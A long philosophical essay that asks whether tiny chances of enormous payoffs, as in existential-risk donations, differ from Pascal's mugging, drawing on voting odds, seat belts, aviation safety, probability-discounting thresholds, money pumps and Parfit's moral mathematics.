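For example, suppose that in a country of 300 million people, electing the better candidate is worth an average of $100 to each person, or $30 billion in total. The $100 is invented, but the average American voter in 2008 did have about a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, which makes k equal to 5. With that chance, a vote has an expected value of $500 to the country as a whole. The voter's own share is less than a thousandth of a cent, so it would be foolish to vote for personal financial gain. In a town of 30,000 people with an equally close race, a voter's chance of being decisive would be 1 in 6,000 and the total benefit would be $3 million, so the expected value would again be $500.

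The expected benefit of a vote varies by state, however. In a swing state where the chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, it is $3,000. In Oklahoma in 2016, where Kremp put the chance at 1 in 30 billion, it would have been $1. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2005) welcomed the paper by Edlin and his co-authors as proof of something the writer had been asserting for years, but noted that it doesn't explain why people vote when one side is bound to win. Some of those people must have other reasons, such as the ones Barnett lists, or be mistaken about the odds.

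Edlin and colleagues also describe a feedback that keeps turnout from collapsing. If fewer people vote, a tie becomes more likely, so each remaining vote is worth more and some people have reason to start voting again. Work on existential risk may have a similar feedback if the earliest contributions reduce the risk most.

Their paper largely explains why people vote rather than justifying it. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) quotes one of the co-authors as saying that voters don't have to perceive the social benefit accurately for it to determine their votes. A person who is badly wrong about which candidate is better still fits the theory, even though her vote does harm in expectation.

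Barnett (2020) also claims that people often should vote for the sake of the outcome. He says the prevailing view, which Jason Brennan and others defend, is that this is irrational because the chance of tipping an election is so small. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, he replies that it is rational if the average social benefit of electing the better candidate is at least twice the individual's cost of voting and the chance of casting the decisive vote is not too low. In a population of N, a chance of 1/N is enough. If an hour at the polls costs a voter $30 and the better candidate is worth an average of $60 to each person, a 1/N chance makes her vote worth $60 in expectation. If a coin toss would settle a tie, her chance of changing the winner by turning up is halved, and she still breaks even.

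Several people have questioned how many real voters pass this test. 200 Proof Liberals' *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a blog post written on the eve of that year's presidential election, praises Barnett's paper but denies that it gives everybody a reason to vote. The post points to the Electoral College and argues that an upset in many states is far less likely than in Barnett's examples. The state-by-state estimates already allow for both points, and in places like Oklahoma the test fails by a wide margin. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (2023), a reply in a philosophy journal, agrees that people have been much too quick to dismiss this reason for voting, but finds it unclear how often Barnett's argument justifies voting.

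A defender of existential risk work only needs the argument to succeed in some elections. If a voter in New Hampshire can reasonably act on a 1 in a million chance because so many other people would benefit, then an act isn't unreasonable just because its chance of success is small and most of the benefit goes to others.

But in an election, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls as the number of people affected rises, so the expected value of a vote stays at $500 whatever the size of the country. A donor's chance of preventing extinction doesn't depend in this way on how many people will live in the future. If she learns that humanity could settle other planets, the stakes may rise a trillionfold while her chance stays the same. This makes her donation better by the standard of expected value, but it also brings her case a little closer to Pascal's mugging.

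### Risks that engineers and astronomers guard against

Lewis thinks people who estimate a risk at, say, 1 in 1,000 are mistaken to worry that by working on it they are falling for Pascal's wager. A risk that is a thousand times smaller is a thousand times less promising to work on, other things being equal, but that doesn't justify ignoring it. He points out that people routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and that we usually call this prudence.

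Lewis's main example is the failure of a jet engine, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours. On a typical flight the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners have more than one engine and can land on the ones that still work. Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator, and before each flight they plan what they would do if an engine stopped during take-off. As a result, an engine failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash. The latest such crashes Lewis could find were from the 1990s, and he considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound on how often they happen.

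These are baseline risks, and one pilot's chance of making a difference is smaller still, as Lewis notes. A pilot who dodges his training or skips the briefing may well cope if an engine fails, so each measure probably prevents much less than one crash per million flights. Yet nobody thinks a pilot who practises diligently for an emergency he will probably never face has fallen for Pascal's mugging.

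Lewis makes a similar point about buildings. He estimates that around one structure per million collapses each year, or fewer, and says the rate is this low because many people take care over design, construction, maintenance and inspection. A sloppy inspection rarely causes a collapse, but we still think well of thorough inspectors. He also argues that if one vote has between a 1/n and a 10/n chance of being decisive in an electorate of n, then anyone who dismisses chances below one in a million would have to give up the altruistic case for voting in any electorate much larger than 10 million.

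His last example is the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. He estimates the risk of a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is looking. Greaves and MacAskill give figures that put the chance of making a difference even lower. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. They assume that a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth would have a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that with warning we could cut that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent, or about 1 in 3 billion for the full $71 million.

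So if people approve of the survey because it might prevent extinction, they approve of acting on a chance far below one in a million. They may have other reasons, though. A one-kilometre asteroid could do terrible damage without killing everyone, and $71 million is not much for a government to spend.

Lewis defends only chances of one in a million or higher, a line he means to be conservative. He regards one in 10 billion as reasonably Pascalian and allows that different rules might apply at 10⁻⁶⁰. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that much smaller chances can also be acceptable if good evidence supports them. Lewis also grants that counting a risk per occasion, per lifetime or per society can move it above or below the line, so he suggests that reaching one in a million on one reasonable way of counting should be enough.

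Lewis also admits that some of the precautions may be excessive. Perhaps slightly laxer airline safety would save enough money to be worth an extra disaster or two a year. But anyone who argued for this would be using expected value, because they would be claiming that the precautions cost more than preventing the harm is worth. Lewis's opponent claims instead that some chances are too small to be worth including in such a calculation at all, which isn't how people normally argue about aviation.

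The comparison also changes what a successful career in this field would look like. Stories about existential risk tend to involve somebody saving the world at the last moment. In safety engineering, a last-minute rescue shows that the system had an intolerable weakness, because good systems survive one person's mistake. A career spent studying near misses, so that the next ones are further from disaster, can be worthwhile without any dramatic success. Lewis hopes that existential risks are as remote as plane crashes and that his own work makes them only slightly more remote. But he says that he and most others in the field think the risks they work on are much more likely than an airliner crash.

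### Seat belts, societies and single donors

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They regard the worry about fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They answer in part that the probabilities may not be small enough to raise this worry. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet.

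They then compare this with what a society could do about advanced AI. They suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Multiplying these gives the spending a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They intend both figures to be conservative, but admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

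The seat belt figure is a baseline risk, so it needs a correction before it can be compared with the society's chance. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that a belt cuts the chance of a fatal accident by a third. The belt then has about a 1 in 3 million chance of saving the driver's life on a 500-mile drive. The correction helps their case, because it makes the society's chance over 30 times as high as the driver's.

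They are less confident about individuals. They imagine that $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and that a philanthropist gives $10,000 and has a proportional effect. Her gift is a millionth of the total, so her chance of preventing extinction is a millionth of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 100 billion. The 2021 working paper gives this as "one in ten billion", which is ten times too high. That would be right if the same reduction cost $1 billion, as in their estimate for AI, so they may have mixed up the two sums.

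| Act | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| A society spends $1 billion on AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | at least 1 in 100,000 |
| A person volunteers on a presidential campaign (Wiblin) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| A talented person spends her career on a global catastrophe (Wiblin) | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion |
| A driver wears a seat belt for 500 miles | 1 in 3 million |
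| A driver wears a seat belt for one mile | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| A donor gives $10,000, if $10 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 reduction | 1 in 100 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill concede that we are unlikely to find ordinary decisions that rely on a probability as small as the donor's and don't seem fanatical. Their closest example is putting on a seat belt to drive one mile, and they wonder whether people do this because of the small chance that it will matter. With the corrected figure, even the seat belt is about 65 times more likely to matter than the donation.

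Wiblin's figures look much better for the individual partly because he considers a whole career. A donor who gave $10,000 every year for 40 years would have a 1 in 2.5 billion chance on the same assumptions, which is not far below the bottom of his range.

The donor's case also depends much more on future people than the society's does. A 1 in 100 billion chance of saving the eight billion people now alive saves 0.08 lives in expectation, while $10,000 spent on bed nets saves 2.5. On the lowest of the paper's three estimates of the future population, 100 trillion people, the donation saves 1,000 lives in expectation, far more than the bed nets. So at these odds, a donor who wants only to protect people alive today should buy the bed nets.

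Faced with the gap between society and the individual, Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuition that a society should act, and to distrust our intuitions about very low probabilities. They cite psychological research showing that people handle such probabilities badly, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their argument. But the seat belt comparison also relies on an intuition about a low probability. For the reply to work, people's judgement must be reliable at around one in a million and unreliable at one in 100 billion. This could be true, because familiar precautions give people some practice with the larger chance, but the comparison alone is not enough to support it.

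Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the argument in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by both supporters and critics. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay written in response, agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical but offers a different explanation. A fanatic would make almost any sacrifice, whereas wearing a seat belt requires almost none. On this view, wearing one is more like picking up a lottery ticket from the ground than giving up near-term charity to fund work on existential risk.

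The essay also objects to measuring the driver's risk per trip. A person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and a driver who buckles up for a short journey may be following a policy that lowers this larger risk. If belts prevent a third of deaths, the policy has about a 1 in 300 chance of saving her life. The donor can adopt a policy too, but 40 years of donations still give her only a 1 in 2.5 billion chance. To approach the driver's odds, she would have to count other people's donations as well. The essay allows this, and accepts the longtermist case for spending much more on the far future.

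## The view that very small chances should be ignored

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* concludes that wearing a seat belt doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Critics who compare the donor to a lottery player go further and think she should act as if her gift will make no difference, much as a sensible person with a lottery ticket doesn't plan on being rich.

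Unlike a lottery ticket, which loses money on average, the donor's gift has an enormous expected return. The best objection to it is that it will almost certainly save nobody. If she gives her few thousand dollars to a malaria charity, she saves a life. If she spends it on reducing the risk of extinction, that person dies, and in 999,999 cases out of a million nobody is saved in exchange. She can say afterwards that the gift was good in expectation, but people who lose a fortune on long shots can often say the same. The philosopher Bradley Monton similarly argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that in some situations people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and close to death.

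The critic can add that everybody already ignores some possibilities. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, borrows a case from Balfour about a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings, so taking it makes her slightly more likely to crash into an envoy's car, keep the envoy from urgent negotiations and thereby set off a nuclear war. A nuclear war would be so bad that even a minute chance of it could outweigh the length of the drive and the price of the food. Smith thinks that taking this possibility into account would make her decision worse as well as slower.

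### Thresholds from Buffon to Monton

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) traces probability discounting to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised an early version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713. In the modern version, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads and then pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His solution was to count very small probabilities as zero.

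Two eighteenth-century French thinkers proposed thresholds below which a chance should be ignored. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody worried about that difference. With Buffon's threshold, a player of the St. Petersburg game counts only the first 13 flips, so the game is worth about $13. With Condorcet's, it is worth about $17.

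The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended discounting for a different reason in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He wanted a sensible value for the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game that has no single expected value. He holds that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, points out that Smith's proposal has two readings. On the one Smith prefers, if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold for ignoring a probability is always lower than the probability of the least likely outcome. If so, Smith's view gives the donor no reason to ignore her chance, and doesn't even give Pascal a reason to ignore the mugger's offer.

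Monton's discounting does apply to such cases. He suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may set their own within reason. At that threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $50.

Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore the donor's one-in-a-million chance, but they would also ignore a vote in any American state in 2016 and the benefit of a seat belt on a 500-mile drive. Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion is far too low to help the critic. The philanthropist's $10,000 had a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction, which is 20,000 times higher. Balfour's pint of beer, with a one in a quadrillion chance of saving humanity, is also above the threshold, although Bostrom's mugger, at one in 10 quadrillion, is below it. No threshold can rule out the donor's chance without also ruling out that of a New Hampshire voter whose chance is one in a million.

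### What exactly to ignore

In the simplest version of the view, naive discounting, a person assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will occur and then maximizes expected value as usual. This version gives the donor no reason to ignore either catastrophe or survival. Whether or not she gives, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent and the chance of survival is about 90 percent, both far above the threshold.

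To dismiss the donor's contribution, the critic has to discount states of the world instead of outcomes. The state in which her gift averts the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million. If she rules out that state, giving and keeping the money differ only in that giving costs her money. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and considers it the strongest of three ways to use discounting against longtermism. The other two are that the risks themselves are negligible and that the future is too small to matter so much. But she warns that some versions of state discounting produce cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that state discounting can lead to collective defeat.

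Naive discounting has trouble even with ordinary gambles. Suppose someone has an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way is treated as a separate outcome, naive discounting ignores them all. It also implies that a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no ticket. A discounter can fix this second problem by using tiny probabilities to break ties, but that doesn't help the donor, who has to pay for her ticket and so doesn't face a tie.

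Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, formulate a better version, which they call tail discounting, though they don't accept it. It ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. For some threshold ε, an outcome is in the left tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is less than ε, and in the right tail if the chance of getting it or something better is less than ε. Tail discounting compares gambles by their expected value outside the tails. Splitting an outcome into many slightly different ones makes little difference, because it doesn't change how much probability lies above or below it.

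However, tail discounting treats the donor's gift almost exactly as expected value does, at least if we consider only two outcomes, catastrophe and survival. With Buffon's threshold, she cuts 0.01 percent of the probability from each end, leaving 99.98 percent. Of that, catastrophe accounts for 9.99 percentage points if she keeps the money and 9.9899 if she gives, so the difference is still about one in a million. Tail discounting could reduce what is at stake, because space settlement and digital minds may belong to the unlikely best cases it ignores. Kosonen thinks the expected number of future people would still be large enough to support longtermism.

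So a person can accept the most defensible form of discounting and still have a reason to give.

### Playing once

Casinos can rely on expected value because they take so many bets. The average result of many independent bets is almost certain to be close to the expected value of one bet. Kosonen calls the defence of expected value based on this fact the long-run argument. It gives somebody who bets only once little reason to rely on expected value.

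Results average out only over a very large number of tries when the chance of success is one in a million. By the formula for separate attempts, an even chance of at least one success takes about 693,000 independent tries, or 1,900 years at one try a day. For the number of successes to be within 10 percent of its expected value with 95 percent probability, about 384 million tries are needed. Humanity also can't go extinct more than once, and if it did go extinct, nobody would be left to win later bets.

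One reader who commented on *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* raised this objection but also suggested an answer. The relevant attempts include those of everyone who could do the same work and might join the cause. One person also acts on many small chances for other reasons, such as when she votes or fastens a seat belt, and a habit of taking small chances into account may be worthwhile across all of them together.

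The critic replies that contributions against one risk are not independent bets. If the baseline risk is 10 percent, at most 100,000 contributions can each remove a full one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Together they would eliminate the risk, but there would still be a 90 percent chance that the catastrophe was never going to happen and the donations made no difference. Enough independent bets can make at least one success almost certain, but the chance that all the donors together avert this catastrophe can't exceed 10 percent, however many of them there are.

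Working on many unrelated risks helps more. If people eliminated seven such risks of 10 percent each, they would have a 52 percent chance of preventing at least one catastrophe. But they would still have only seven independent chances to prevent one, even if a million people worked on each risk.

The rejoinder shows that the donor can't count on a long run, but not that she needs one. A patient who will only ever have one heart operation still has good reason to choose the hospital where she is less likely to die. Kosonen also thinks the long-run argument is too weak to establish that people should always maximize expected value, and illustrates this with a dialogue in which Satan makes Pascal an offer.

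Suppose Satan offers Pascal a bet on a coin heavily biased towards tails. If it lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will repeat the offer. The chance of even one head in 20 million rounds is negligible, but the prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value every time. Pascal keeps accepting, and the likely result is a billion years of torture. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy in the long run, so anyone who justifies maximizing expected value by what is likely to work best over many bets should make an exception in this case.

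Another defence of expected value applies even to a choice made only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions behaves as if she were maximizing the expected value of some scale of utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another is independence, which requires that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the outcome is otherwise the same. But Kosonen notes that the standard versions of these conditions imply that utility has an upper limit, so someone who defends expected value in this way can't assume that saving a trillion times as many people always has a trillion times the utility.

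### Reaching one in a million by small steps

Beckstead and Thomas use a story about a woman on her deathbed to test our reluctance to take long shots. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and she dies that night.

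Suppose the donor can save one life for certain, and each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the probability of saving them by 1 percent. If the cuts were bigger, it would take fewer trades to reach the donor's odds.

| Trades accepted | Chance of saving anyone | Lives saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 followed by 100 zeros |
| 500 | 0.66% | 1 followed by 500 zeros |
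| 916 | 1 in 9,958 | 1 followed by 916 zeros |
| 917 | 1 in 10,058 | 1 followed by 917 zeros |
| 1,375 | about 1 in a million | 1 followed by 1,375 zeros |

Suppose she would rather save the one life for certain than take the last gamble. If her preferences are transitive, she must refuse at least one of the trades. If she would refuse the last gamble however large the prize, there must be some 1 percent cut that no increase in the prize could make up for.

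Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles must have an unattractive feature: it is reckless (their word for fanatical), it is timid, or it rejects transitivity. A timid theory implies that some slight decreases in the probability of a prize outweigh any increase in its size.

Discounters become timid at an odd point. A follower of Buffon accepts the first 916 trades, giving up a guaranteed life for a 1 in 9,958 chance of a larger prize. She then refuses to let the chance fall to 1 in 10,058, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which a discounter sees creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

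One might answer that when the prize is so enormous, even a 1 percent cut in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas break the cut into smaller steps. They start with a raffle ticket that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In an improved version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, but 1 percent of the time the mechanism fails and it saves only 999. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each version looks much better than the one before, but after 1,000 changes a winning ticket saves nobody if the mechanism fails, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

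This argument is especially awkward for tail discounting. If the raffle's chance of winning is 1 in 9,958 and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a tail discounter must refuse the first change, even though the new version saves ten times as many people in 99 out of 100 winning cases and only one fewer in the other. She ignores the right tail, which contains nearly all the probability of winning, and in the small part that remains the new version saves 999 people instead of 1,000.

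A threshold also allows objectionable long shots above it. With a threshold of 10 in a million, a discounter should still give up any certain benefit for an 11 in a million chance of some sufficiently great one, though Beckstead and Thomas see little difference between the two chances. They mention that a vague threshold might ease the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

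Someone can refuse the later trades without using a threshold if they hold that the value of extra lives has an upper limit. But this view can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was also wonderful, though they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the value of the world is already close to the limit, and hardly anything can improve it. An act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true might therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

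### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the conclusion that discounters want to avoid. In the main example of his 2022 paper in *Ethics*, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, with a tiny chance that her gift, and only her gift, will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is that she should save the one person. He admits that most people who accept the other answer do so only because expected value theory implies it, but he thinks there are better reasons to accept it.

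He first argues that we shouldn't trust the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people are this insensitive to small probabilities, their reluctance to fund the research is weak evidence. But the same findings weaken the seat belt comparison.

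Wilkinson then argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. A person who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. She must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd weight to minute differences in probability. Her choices must also depend on remote events she can't affect, even ones in ancient Egypt, and she must often reject a ranking of two gambles that she already knows she would accept if she learned more.

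Kosonen shows how remote events become relevant, using an argument taken from a paper by Russell and similar to one of Wilkinson's. Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving 11. Suppose also that we can't affect how many people survive on a distant planet. In the cases where our gamble would succeed, nobody there survives. In the remaining 90 percent of cases, the number of survivors is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so each number has a 9 percent probability. The totals for both planets are as follows.

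| Total number of lives saved | Probability if we take the sure life | Probability if we gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from saving one life to saving 11 and changes nothing else. It therefore gives at least as high a chance of reaching any total, and a higher chance of reaching some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it makes it hard to deny that the gamble is better here. If what happens on the distant planet is irrelevant to our choice, the gamble is better even without the planet. The same argument with a million possible numbers of survivors shows that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people is better than saving one for certain. The argument also works for smaller probabilities, and it doesn't assume that people should maximize expected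 value.

A discounter has to reject one of the two principles, and the second is easier to challenge. Russell proved that it contradicts stochastic dominance if it also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game. Someone who rejects that general version might also reject the version restricted to finitely many outcomes, but she would still have to explain why, in a case with 11 possible totals, strangers on another planet should affect whether we take the sure life.

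Another theory requires only that people avoid stochastically dominated choices. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explores it in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). The theory often lets people decline tiny chances of vast payoffs, and in that sense supports the view that they may ignore such chances. But which chances they may ignore depends on the other payoffs in the choice and on how uncertain they are about the rest of the world. The theory sets no general threshold, so a critic can't use it to dismiss the donor merely because her chance is one in a million.

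Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. The fanatic must then take seriously Pascal's original wager and every other story in which somebody promises an infinite reward.

### Money pumps

Another common objection to discounting is that a trader could exploit someone who does it by using a money pump, a series of offers that leads her to pay for what she could have kept for free. Kosonen thinks this may be one of the hardest problems for every version of the view.

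The following example adapts one of hers, with invented figures. A woman ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. She owns ticket B, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $100. If it wins, a trader will offer to exchange the $100 for ticket A, which will then have a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 million. She knows that she would accept, because that chance is well above her threshold. But today A has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying anything, so she considers it worthless. Leaving the offer open would in effect swap B for A. She therefore pays the trader five cents to withdraw the offer, although she could have kept B for nothing by declining it.

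The trick works because the threshold violates independence. She prefers a 1 in 100 chance of $1 million to $100, but she prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of that gamble. The trader can push any probability below her threshold by placing one gamble inside another.

She could avoid the loss by resolving now to refuse the exchange and then keeping her word. But if ticket B wins, she will have to turn down a 1 in 100 chance of $1 million for the sake of $100, which she would never normally do.

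Fanatics can be exploited in a similar way. Kosonen describes someone who owns a version of the St. Petersburg game that always pays one unit more than the original. Its result will be finite, and she values an unplayed game more than any finite result, so once she sees the result she will pay $100 to exchange it for the original game. Foreseeing this, she pays $50 beforehand to prevent the offer. Money pumps are therefore a weak reason to prefer fanaticism to discounting. They more strongly support maximising expected utility with an upper limit on utility, which satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

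### Dividing a risk

Probabilities below a threshold can add up to one above it, as in Wiblin's group of 100. If each member has a 1 in 500,000 chance of achieving some great good, the group has a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000. Under Buffon's threshold, the group should go ahead, but each member, judging only by their own chance, should not take part.

Small risks can also add up within one person's life. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who did this every day for 60 years would have about a 16 percent chance of serious injury. Buffon's own figure, a man's 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, grows to about 3.6 percent over a year if the daily risk stays the same, which is a good reason to write a will.

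The risk of a catastrophe can be divided just as easily. Kosonen notes that the chance of a pandemic destroying humanity between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 may be tiny, and so may the chance for the next hour. It would be absurd to ignore the total risk for that reason, but naive discounting seems to require this. Barrington (2022) likewise argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable states makes a person's decisions depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

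A risk can also be spread over many people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If we ignore that chance for each person, the shot improves everyone's prospects, yet the bullet will probably hit somebody. A discounter who wants to condemn the shot has to give up the principle that an option is better overall if it gives each person better prospects.

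The natural repair is to apply the threshold to whole policies, such as the driver's policy of always wearing a seat belt. The discounter can then tell people to look every time they cross the road. If the donor gives every year for 40 years and each gift has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, her policy has about a 1 in 25,000 chance, which Buffon would still ignore and Condorcet would not. The result then depends on how many acts belong to one policy and whether a policy can include other people's acts. If it can, the discounter may have to count the donor's contribution, as Kosonen argues.

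### Recent replies from defenders

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of deciding which outcomes to ignore leads either to cyclic preferences or to judgements as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

Martin Smith is among those who still defend ignoring small risks, though he identifies them by how much explanation they would need rather than by their probability. In his reply to Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, he considers two actions that have the same results except in a state the agent may ignore, where one does worse. Critics object that his theory allows the agent to choose the worse action. Smith says he could accept this, because if the agent may legitimately ignore the state, she may also treat the actions as equivalent. He also offers to break such ties by ordinary expected utility, so that the agent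 would never choose an action that does worse in some states and better in none.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also insist that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks, however unlikely. Smith disagrees and points to the shopper example, in which the risk is nuclear war, about as extreme as a risk can be.

In 2024, Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson criticised the theory of risk behind Smith's proposal, using the claim that risks add up. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory, especially its notion of maximal risk, avoids their criticisms to an extent. This modest reply defends a theory that doesn't measure risk by probability alone, so it offers little help to someone with a numerical threshold like Buffon's, who still has to explain why a person should look before crossing the road.

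Smith's version of the view is also milder than the critic's. He allows people to ignore risks that fall outside his threshold but doesn't require them to, and they may always choose by ordinary expected utility instead. A person could therefore defend declining to give if her chance of making a difference were among the possibilities she may ignore. But she couldn't call a donor irrational, because the donor may count the same chance and give.

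## The view that the group's chance is what counts

If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Some philosophers conclude that a person should consider what everyone can achieve together before dismissing her own contribution. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit defended an early version of this idea in 1984 but withdrew it four years later.

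### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit (1984) disagrees with the common claim that no single person's altruism makes a difference when a great many people act. He devotes a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* to five mistakes that people make in working out the effects of their actions.

One mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit defends voting with much the same calculation as Edlin and his co-authors, using a 1 in 100 million chance of being decisive and a population of 200 million. He then considers a nuclear engineer. Most of us believe she should think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it may be silly for her to think about the same chance of killing one. It also matters how often people run the risk. Suppose, to put invented numbers on his example, that 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing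 and causing a catastrophe. If the designers ignore all these chances, there is a 63 percent probability of a catastrophe within ten days.

A small chance can matter either because the stakes are high or because people take it many times. The stakes can justify a vote without any appeal to what the electorate can do together. Repetition gives a person some reason to think about the group even if she thinks each chance is too small to bother with by itself.

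Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to ignore effects that nobody can notice. In his example, a thousand desperately thirsty, wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, hardly anyone has a reason to add her pint, yet all the pints together would relieve terrible suffering. Parfit offers two explanations of why each altruist should add her pint. It may make a man's thirst slightly less painful without his noticing, or she should contribute because she belongs to a group that together helps the men a great deal. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore such effects but calls Parfit's main arguments "highly questionable".

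The appeal to the group matters more when one person's act changes nothing. Suppose two men shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man makes the outcome worse, given what the other does, because Parfit would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither does anything wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that each acts wrongly because they kill him together. Likewise, he thought a person may be obliged to do something that benefits nobody by itself if it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people.

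### Sharing the credit

A person doesn't always have reason to join a group just because it does a lot of good. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joined them, she could claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without her, so her joining them would save no one else and leave the ten to die.
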